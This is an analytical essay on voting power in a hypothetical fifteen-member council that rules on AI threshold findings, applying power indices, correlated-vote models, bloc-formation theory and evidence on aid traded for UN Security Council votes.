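On the council at quota 8, each 0.01 of correlation cuts a member's probability of being critical by 7% of its uncorrelated value. A correlation of 0.1 therefore lowers it from 0.209 to 0.063, and a correlation of 1/7 would lower it to zero. Above 1/7, the formula no longer works and the probabilities have to come from numerical optimisation. In Kaniovski's example of four voters with a quota of three, a correlation of 0.2 lowers the probability from 0.375 to 0.30.

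Positive correlation among the other states' votes reduces an independent state's power because it makes lopsided votes more common and close ones rarer. Negative correlation makes close votes more common, so an independent state gains power when the others tend to split.

How often states vote yes can matter even more than how correlated their votes are. If the other fourteen states vote independently but each votes yes 80% of the time, a state is critical at quota 8 in only 0.9% of votes, 96% below the Penrose–Banzhaf measure. Kaniovski concludes that the measure can't forecast how often a voter will be decisive.

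His finding that correlation reduces power holds for simple majorities but not for every quota. In the Bahadur example above, a correlation of 0.1 raises the probability of being critical at quota 10 from 8.6% to 12.0%. When states vote independently with a yes rate of 0.8, the number of yes votes is usually well above the quota, and correlation makes totals close to the quota more common.

In *Measuring voting power in games with correlated votes using Bahadur's parametrisation*, Kaniovski and Das (2015) simulated all possible voting games with up to six players and compared the two standard measures, the Shapley–Shubik index and the Penrose–Banzhaf measure, with the probability of being critical. Both measures tended to overstate power when votes were positively correlated, but the Shapley–Shubik index was closer to that probability in most scenarios. It was also closer for the EU Council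 of Ministers.

Philip Straffin showed in 1977 that the Shapley–Shubik index equals a voter's probability of being critical if all voters share a single yes rate, drawn at random between 0 and 1 for each proposal. Under that assumption, any two voters' votes have a correlation of 1/3, so the index has some correlation built in.

In the council, either measure can be closer to the probability that a state is critical. At quota 8, with yes rates of one half and a correlation of 0.1, a state is critical 6.3% of the time. The Shapley–Shubik index (6.7%) is close to this, while the Penrose–Banzhaf measure (20.9%) is far off. At quota 10, with yes rates of 0.8 and the same correlation, a state is critical 12.0% of the time, and the Penrose–Banzhaf measure (12.2%) is much closer. Six-player simulations are therefore weak grounds for always using the Shapley–Shubik index on a body of fifteen.

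Kaniovski and Leech tested the Penrose–Banzhaf measure on real votes. Their behavioural power index averages the probability that a voter is critical given that it voted yes and the probability that it is critical given that it voted no. They weight the two equally, however often the voter votes yes, because, like Braham and Holler, they exclude a voter's own preferences from the measure of its power.

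The study used three groups of nine US Supreme Court justices, one each from the eras of Chief Justices Warren, Burger and Rehnquist, and counted a vote for the party that brought the case as a yes. If the justices voted by independent coin tosses, each would be critical 27.3% of the time.

| Court | Cases | Average correlation | Lowest and highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warren | 416 | 0.67 | 0.009–0.063 |
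| Burger | 1,110 | 0.39 | 0.059–0.106 |
| Rehnquist | 683 | 0.50 | 0.070–0.142 |

All 27 scores are below 0.273, and the highest is about half that. The average yes rates were fairly close to one half (0.63, 0.47 and 0.54), so most of the gap comes from correlation. Kaniovski and Leech also used a method of Coleman's to calculate how many independent voters would produce the same spread in the vote totals, and got 1.5, 2.2 and 1.8 instead of nine.

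The scores of individual justices are harder to trust. Justice Powell has the lowest score on the Burger court, although Frank and Shapley had placed him near the centre a few years earlier. A centrist should usually be on the winning side of a 5–4 decision, and every vote on that side is critical, so his score should have been among the highest.

### Never critical, but not powerless

All these corrections treat being critical as the measure of influence, which Machover doubts. In his example, five voters decide by simple majority. The 20 divisions with two or three yes votes never occur, and the other 12 are equally likely. Every vote is thus unanimous or 4–1, so each voter's probability of being critical is zero. Yet Machover calls it absurd to say that the five have no influence over the outcome, since nobody else decides it.

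Counting how often a voter is on the winning side doesn't solve the problem, because a voter can win often without having any influence. If a dictator and a dummy, a voter whose vote can never change the outcome, happen to want the same things, both win every time. On the council, a small state that always agrees with a successful bloc would look powerful for the same reason. *Probabilistic Aspects of Voting, Intransitivity and Manipulation* (2020) similarly distinguishes influence from statistical effect, because a dummy that always votes for the expected winner can show a large effect but has no influence.

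Kaniovski accepts the result of zero. In his slides, he uses a starker case, in which three voters are always unanimous, and concludes that they "may have power, but they have no voting power". Any influence they have must come from something other than casting a vote, such as persuasion. This position is consistent, but it leaves out the kind of power that matters most in a bloc. If five states always copy the United States, persuading the United States can change six votes.

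Bovens and Beisbart (2007), in *Measuring Influence for Dependent Voters*, propose a measure that includes this. It asks how much the chance of each outcome would have changed if a voter had voted the other way:

D = P(i votes no) × [chance of adoption had i voted yes − chance of adoption given that i voted no] + P(i votes yes) × [chance of failure had i voted no − chance of failure given that i voted yes]

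To find what would have happened, the analyst changes i's vote and lets the change spread only to the voters whom i influences. *Measuring voting power for dependent voters through causal models* (Bovens and Beisbart, 2011) describes the result as an average treatment effect, the quantity that a drug trial estimates. If votes are independent and equally likely to be yes or no, this effect equals the Penrose–Banzhaf measure.

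The main example has three judges deciding by majority. Thomas copies Scalia 90% of the time, and Ginsburg votes independently. Scalia's influence is 0.9, Thomas's 0.5 and Ginsburg's 0.1. When Scalia changes his vote, Thomas usually changes his too, but a change by Thomas doesn't affect Scalia's vote. Ginsburg faces two colleagues who nearly always agree. The measure also settles Machover's case of the dummy, because if the voting rule makes Scalia a dictator, his influence is 1 and the others' is 0, even if Thomas always agrees with him.

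In the five-voter case, the scores depend on assumptions about who influences whom. Bovens and Beisbart assume a chain in which the first voter influences the other four, the second influences the last three, and so on. The scores then fall from 2/3 to 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and 0. The fourth score is only one of several possible values between 0 and 1/3, because calculating it requires knowing how the fifth voter would react to a 2–2 split, which never happens. Any other order of the five voters would fit the same voting record equally well. If no voter influenced any other, all five would score zero, the result Machover called absurd.

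### Who follows whom

A voting record can't show which of these explanations is right. If Thomas and Scalia agree 90% of the time because they share an ideology, the correlation is the same as before, but Scalia's influence drops from 0.9 to 0.5.

States' votes can be correlated even without shared loyalties. *The Geometry of the State Space, Correlated Voting of Independent Voters* (Klößner and Schmidtchen, 2013) shows that this happens whenever some proposals are more attractive than others. Suppose half of all threshold findings are popular, with a yes rate of 95%, half are disputed, with a yes rate of 65%, and each state decides independently on each finding. Across all findings, the states' votes still have a correlation of 0.14. A lone opponent at quota 10 then blocks 29% of findings, compared with 13% if votes were uncorrelated with the same average yes rate.

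Correlated votes also complicate the blocking probability. If the United States tends to oppose disputed findings, those findings will fail more often than others whether or not its vote changes the outcome. *On influence and compromise in two-tier voting systems* (2018) makes the general point, in terms of sampling, that when votes are correlated, one vote contains information about the rest.

Suppose the council's leader has five allies with a follow rate of 0.9 and votes yes on 80% of findings. The voting records would be exactly the same whether the allies copy the leader or all six states tend to react alike to something about each finding, without influencing one another.

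| Leader and five allies, quota 10 | Allies copy the leader | Shared reaction |
|---|---|---|
| Findings that fail when the leader votes no | 93.6% | 93.6% |
| Probability that the leader is critical | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Bovens–Beisbart measure, leader | 0.93 | 0.06 |
| Bovens–Beisbart measure, each ally | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Findings that would still fail if someone persuaded the leader to vote yes | 0.5% | 74.6% |

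Whether the allies copy the leader or merely react alike doesn't matter for forecasting whether a finding will fail, but it matters a great deal to a diplomat who wants to save the finding. If the allies copy the leader, winning over that one state is nearly always enough. If the six states merely react alike, the diplomat has to work on several of them, and the leader may not be the easiest to persuade.

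Bovens and Beisbart anticipate the objection that their measure requires causal information analysts rarely have. They reply that nobody can measure this kind of influence without it, and that uncertainty about the causes should carry over into the result. They suggest getting the information from timing, since a voter who always decides after another can't have influenced the other's decision, or from an experiment that changes one voter's position and records which other voters change theirs.

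When states vote simultaneously, the timing of their votes does little to show whether allies followed the United States or shared its interests, though the timing of earlier diplomacy can help, as with the American cables of 1954. The closest thing to an experiment is the American change of position on military AI, which few states matched. Washington may not have pressed its allies on those votes, and it might press them much harder over a finding against an American company. But on this evidence, an analyst should assume a low follow rate for most American allies on AI and attribute most of their past agreement with the United States to shared interests.

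## Whether allies gain from a bloc, and whether they stay in it

An ally's follow rate depends partly on what it gets in return for its vote. An analyst who puts five states in a bloc assumes that each has a reason to join and a reason to stay. The analyst can test part of that assumption using the voting rule alone. The rest depends on what leading states offer their allies.

### Annexation and alliance

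*Annexations and Alliances* (Felsenthal and Machover, 2000) distinguishes two ways a bloc can form. In an annexation, one voter takes control of other voters' votes, as when a shareholder buys other people's shares. In an alliance, the members first vote among themselves and then all cast the winning side's vote in the full assembly. Because an alliance is voluntary, it makes sense only if every member ends up with more power than it had alone, whereas an annexation only has to benefit the annexer.

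They use the Penrose–Banzhaf measure. A member of an alliance affects the outcome when its vote decides the internal vote and the bloc's votes then decide the result in the assembly. If all voters toss coins, these two events are independent, so their probabilities multiply:

Member's power = (its power in the internal vote) × (the bloc's power in the assembly)

Comparing a bloc's influence with the total its members had before they formed it is not a reliable test of whether they gain. Several voters can be critical in the same division, so the total counts some divisions more than once. The comparison would work for a prize that the winners share.

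For example, if a proposal needs four yes votes from six voters, each voter has a power of 5/16. If three of them form a bloc, its power is 7/8, less than their combined 15/16. But if the three decide the bloc's vote by majority, each has a power of 1/2 inside the bloc and therefore 7/16 overall, so all three gain.

The simple test can also fail in the other direction. Under the weighted votes then used in the EU's Council of Ministers, a bloc of Germany, the Netherlands and Luxembourg would have had slightly more power than its members had in total when voting separately (0.1975 against 0.1951), but no internal voting rule would have left all three at least as powerful as before. Felsenthal and Machover also prove that an alliance of two voters never benefits both, so a leader with a single ally cannot offer that ally a gain in voting power.

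### Five allies at a quota of 10

Suppose the United States and four allies form the only bloc on the fifteen-member council. With a quota of 10, the bloc is critical when five to nine of the ten independents vote yes.

Power of the bloc = (252 + 210 + 120 + 45 + 10) ÷ 1,024 = 637/1,024 = 0.622

If the bloc decides by internal majority, a member is critical inside it when the other four split evenly, which has a probability of 6/16 = 0.375. Each member's power on the council is then 0.622 × 0.375 = 0.233, nearly double the 0.122 it would have without a bloc. If the United States decides alone, it has the full 0.622 and its allies have none. Dividing the bloc's power equally among its members would hide this difference.

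Penrose's formula converts these figures into how often a state gets the outcome it wants. Without a bloc, it does so 56% of the time. In an alliance with an internal vote, that rises to 62%, although the state has to vote against its own view 31% of the time. If it follows the leader, it gets its way 50% of the time, no better than chance. The same reasoning applies to a Chinese bloc of three, if it is the only bloc. China would have a power of 0.368 if it alone decided the bloc's vote, while an internal majority vote would give each member 0.184.

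If the United States or China asks an ally to follow its vote, the ally should want a say in the bloc's decision or some other compensation. The leader has little reason to grant an equal say, because if the bloc decided by internal majority, three allies could commit the United States to vote for a finding against an American model.

As a compromise, the United States could have more votes inside the bloc than each ally. Suppose it has two votes, each of the four allies has one, and a yes needs four of the six votes. The bloc could then support a finding that the United States opposed only if all four allies agreed. The United States would have a power of 0.389 and each ally 0.156, so everyone would still gain. If the United States had three votes and a yes needed four of the seven, each ally's power would drop to 0.078, and the allies would do better on their own.

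A bloc could also be a pact of mutual protection, in which all five members refuse a finding whenever one of them objects. If every state is equally likely to vote yes or no, each member's power falls to 0.039. But if every state votes yes 80% of the time, each member's power rises from 0.086 to 0.363. A finding that a member opposes would then fail 89% of the time instead of 13%, but one it supports would pass only 47% of the time instead of 96%. Such a pact would suit a state that mainly fears findings against its own companies. That description fits the United States and China better than most of their allies.

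### A prisoner's dilemma?

A bloc also affects the states outside it. The statistician Andrew Gelman argues in *Forming Voting Blocs and Coalitions as a Prisoner's Dilemma* (2003) that this can leave everyone worse off. In his example, nine voters decide by simple majority, and each has a power of 0.273. If three of them form a bloc with an internal majority vote, their power rises to 0.391 and that of the other six falls to 0.156. The six can raise their power to 0.250 by forming two blocs of three, but then all nine have 0.250, less than they started with.

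All nine would then gain by dissolving the blocs. Three of them could then gain by forming a bloc again. Gelman conjectures that if voters keep making whatever change helps them immediately, no set of blocs will last.

He also calculates that the best size for a single bloc under simple majority rule is roughly 1.4 times the square root of the number of voters, or about five on a council of fifteen. At a quota of 10, however, the best size for a bloc that decides by internal majority is nine.

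Gelman's dilemma depends on more than bloc size. The table shows each state's power on the council when blocs have five members and decide by internal majority.

| Each state's power | Coin toss, quota 8 | Coin toss, quota 10 | Yes rate 0.8, quota 8 | Yes rate 0.8, quota 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No blocs | 0.209 | 0.122 | 0.009 | 0.086 |
| In the only bloc | 0.334 | 0.233 | 0.049 | 0.136 |
| Outside the only bloc | 0.070 | 0.124 | 0.018 | 0.023 |
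| All in three blocs of five | 0.188 | 0.188 | 0.017 | 0.017 |

When only one bloc forms, its members gain power in every column. If votes are coin tosses and the quota is 8, a single bloc reduces outsiders' power by two thirds, and three blocs leave every state with less power than if there were no blocs, as Gelman predicts. If the quota is 10, a single bloc slightly raises an outsider's power, from 0.122 to 127/1,024 = 0.124, and all fifteen states gain if they divide into three blocs.

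The results at quota 10 reverse when states usually vote yes. Outsiders then lose almost three quarters of their power, and three blocs reduce everyone's power by four fifths. (It probably wouldn't go that far. Once two blocs exist, the last five states have 0.045 each if they stay independent, so a third bloc would hurt them.)

With three blocs of five states, a finding needs the support of two blocs to pass under either quota. When each state is equally likely to vote yes or no, this makes the outcome under a two-thirds quota much less one-sided than it would be without blocs, so individual votes matter more often. When states mostly vote yes, 99% of findings pass and individual votes rarely matter.

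Gelman also argues that like-minded voters gain nothing from a bloc. This is true if allies always want the same thing, because the bloc then never changes any of their votes and so can't change any outcome. By his approximation, three equal voters all benefit if their yes rates are between 0.21 and 0.79, so a rate of 0.8 falls just outside the range. But the approximation is based on all vote totals near the quota being about equally likely, which isn't true of this council. An exact calculation for three allies at quota 10 gives each a power of 0.135 in a bloc, compared with 0.086 alone.

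### Which blocs would last

In *Further Reflections on the Expediency and Stability of Alliances* (2006), Felsenthal and Machover dispute Gelman's conclusion that blocs are always unstable. They assume that voters think ahead and expect others to retaliate. Five of Gelman's nine voters could form a bloc that decides every vote, giving each member a power of 0.375, and the other four could not stop them. Three of the five might want to form a smaller group inside the bloc, but the two they excluded could leave and form a new majority with the outsiders.

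For fifteen voters under simple majority, their theorem implies that any alliance of 3 to 13 members can benefit all of its members, but only alliances of 8 or 9 are also stable. A smaller bloc is vulnerable to a rival one. Members of a five-state bloc have more power (0.334) than members of an eight-state bloc (0.273), but eight of the ten outsiders could unite and reduce the five members' power to zero. A bloc of ten is unstable because nine of its members could expel the tenth and raise their own power from 0.246 to 0.273.

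Small alliances can do better under a two-thirds rule. In one of Felsenthal and Machover's examples, five voters need four yes votes, and three of them form an alliance. Each member's power rises from 1/4 to 3/8, the two outsiders keep their 1/4, and no voter has a reason to change the arrangement.

On the fifteen-member council at quota 10, a state that left a five-state bloc alone would lose power if the bloc's members vote internally by coin toss. Its power would drop from 0.233 to between 0.084 and 0.172, depending on how the remaining four settled ties. But five outsiders could reduce the bloc's advantage by forming a second bloc, which would raise their own power from 0.124 to 0.188 each and lower that of the first bloc's members to 0.188. If the second bloc had only three members, like the Chinese bloc in the 5–3–7 example, each member of the American bloc would have 0.217, each member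 of the Chinese bloc 0.180 and each of the seven independents 0.086.

The United States and its allies can have different interests in adding a sixth member to their bloc. If the United States decides the bloc's vote alone, the sixth member raises its power from 0.622 to 0.746. If the members vote internally, each member's power stays at about 0.233, because the bloc's extra influence on the council only makes up for each member's smaller say inside the bloc. By this measure, the existing allies have no reason to help recruit the sixth member, which would give the bloc a veto.

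Under a unanimity rule, states outside an alliance gain even more than those inside it, which tempts members to leave. Felsenthal and Machover find that only alliances of three or five members can withstand this temptation, and they would expect fifteen voters to form three groups of five. Each voter's power would then be 0.094, compared with 0.00006 if all fifteen decided separately. Power rises because members agree to be outvoted within their group, so a finding could pass with nine supporters, three in each group. A government that insists on consensus because it wants a veto would be unlikely to accept that.

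All these results depend on the assumption that members want only voting power. Real governing coalitions don't fit that assumption well. Felsenthal and Machover reanalysed 77 of them and found only seven in which no partner lost power by joining. They suggest that power may matter more in international organisations, where voters can form alliances but don't have to. This would be hard to test because such alliances are often tacit.

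The early European Economic Community offers a possible example. Luxembourg had one vote in its council, but under the weights and quota in use, that vote could never change the result. An alliance with Belgium and the Netherlands, deciding by internal majority, would have given Luxembourg as much power as either partner without reducing theirs. This might explain why Luxembourg accepted the voting rule, though Felsenthal and Machover admit that the treaty's signatories may not have noticed the problem.

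### What leading states pay for votes

If an ally loses voting power by following the leader, the leader may have to offer it something else. Foreign aid to elected members of the UN Security Council is the best-studied case. *How Much Is a Seat on the Security Council Worth?* (Kuziemko and Werker, 2006) used US data from 1946 to 2001 to compare the aid that developing countries received while they held a seat with what they received in other years.

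American aid was 59% higher during a country's time on the Council, though the increase was statistically significant only at the 10% level. The effect was clearer when years were sorted by how often the New York Times mentioned the Council. Members' American aid rose by nearly 170% in the third of years with the most mentions, but did not rise significantly in the third with the fewest. Countries start campaigning for a seat years in advance, so they couldn't have timed their terms to coincide with a crisis.

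The timing also suggests that the seat itself caused the increase in aid. Aid rose in the year a country won election, stayed high for the two years of its term and then returned to roughly its earlier level. The increase averaged about $16 million a year, or $45 million in the busiest years, in 1996 dollars.

Kuziemko and Werker couldn't test whether the aid changed any votes, because nobody knows how the recipients would have voted without it. The United States has punished at least one country for its vote, cutting Yemen's aid after Yemen refused to vote for the use of force against Iraq.

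In *Bilateral or Multilateral?*, Dreher, Lang and colleagues (2021) collected every member's vote on 2,530 Council decisions from 1946 to 2015. They then compared elected members with countries not on the Council, adjusting for general differences between countries and between years.

| Change in money received | Always voted with the US that year | Broke with the US at least once |
|---|---|---|
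| US aid | +42% | no significant change |
| IMF loans | +51% | no significant change |
| World Bank loans | +51% | no significant change |

The pattern held when Dreher and colleagues controlled for how closely each country's votes in the General Assembly matched those of the United States. They also found that the United States tended to reward friendly governments with its own aid and more distant ones through the IMF and World Bank, where its role is less visible to voters at home. An analyst who looks only at bilateral aid could therefore miss payments to states that don't look like American allies.

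None of this establishes a follow rate. Some of these governments would have voted with the United States anyway and were rewarded for it. The difference between loyal and disloyal members was not statistically significant for World Bank loans. But if a government can lose the whole increase by defecting once, it has a strong reason to stay loyal throughout its term.

There is less evidence on trade. In *The Geoeconomics of Imports*, Chen and Wu (2026) quote an Associated Press report that American diplomats hinted at more trade in 2003 if Chile, then on the UN Security Council, backed them over Iraq. Chen and Wu use Security Council elections to study whether the United States steers imports towards countries whose votes it wants, and note that causal evidence of such deliberate steering is scarce.

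*Canary in the Coal Mine* uses repeated General Assembly resolutions to track which governments move towards or away from China's position. It reports statistical evidence that China used diplomatic and economic means in the Assembly. *Balancing Between Powers*, a poster presented at a conference in April 2026, examines trade dependence on both powers and concludes that trade ties affect how states vote on general diplomacy but matter less under strategic and security pressure. If that is right, trade figures would not predict votes on a threshold finding well, because such a finding would be a security matter for both powers.

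### Ten elected seats

A leader would have more reason to pay for votes on the threshold council than on the Security Council. Each elected member of the Security Council has less than 0.2% of the power on the Shapley–Shubik index because of the vetoes, according to a study that Kuziemko and Werker cite. In a fifteen-member council without vetoes, each member has 6.7%, more than thirty times as much.

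The leader would also be asking for something easier than what the United States asks of other Security Council members. The United States can block a resolution there alone, so it needs other members mainly to pass one, and Dreher and colleagues note that it values unanimous support. A leader that wanted to stop a finding on the threshold council would only need enough states to withhold a yes vote, so a government embarrassed to oppose the finding openly could abstain.

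At quota 10, the United States would need five such states. Paying each of them the $45 million increase typical of a busy year would cost $225 million a year, a small sum for a superpower with a major AI company at stake. This total is only illustrative, because $45 million is an average increase in aid to developing countries, not the price of a vote. A wealthy elected member such as Denmark would want something other than aid.

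Almost no allies joined the United States in voting against the UN's AI panel, but the United States had little reason to spend money on a vote it was going to lose by more than a hundred. The vote is therefore weak evidence of how allies would behave on a council where their votes could decide the outcome. The follow rate from such votes works best as a starting point, with a second calculation for the case in which the leader pays.

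### Three checks on an assumed bloc

The first check is to remove the marginal ally, the member most likely to leave based on its record. With a quota of 10 and unaligned states voting yes 80% of the time, a six-state bloc still blocks 89% of findings after losing one member, but only 68% after losing two.

The analyst should also ask what the marginal ally would gain by leaving. When votes are modelled as coin tosses, an ally that leaves a five-state bloc whose leader decides alone raises its voting power from zero to 0.128. Unless aid, trade or protection outweighs that gain, there is no obvious reason to expect the ally to stay.

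The second thing to test is a change of government. In 1988 Ecuador elected a president who reversed many of its pro-American policies, and it joined the Security Council three years later. American aid fell, but World Bank lending rose from $45 million in 1989 to $213 million in 1990. Ecuador then supported the American position on 12 resolutions about Iraq and abstained on two. Dreher and colleagues present this as an example of indirect payment, though one country's history can't show that the loans decided its votes.

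An analyst could rerun the calculation, treating as independent each ally whose votes changed after its last change of government. If two of the leader's five allies were treated this way, the blocking probability would again fall to 68%. The check should also cover the leading state's own elections, since a new administration may stop asking for votes or want a different result.

Finally, half of the elected council seats in the draft treaty come up for election each year, so a list of allies can be out of date within months. Regional seats limit how much the membership can change. On the Security Council, two elected seats normally go to Western Europe, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, one to Eastern Europe, two to Latin America and the Caribbean, and five to Africa and Asia.

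In most years, the holders of the first three of those elected seats could join the United States, Britain and France in a Western bloc of six, enough to block at quota 10. If the Eastern European seat went to a state outside the bloc, the remaining five would be one too few. China and Russia would need at least four partners to block, mostly from the seven seats for Africa, Asia and Latin America. Aid to those members would stop being useful when their terms ended, and the leader would have to start again with their successors.
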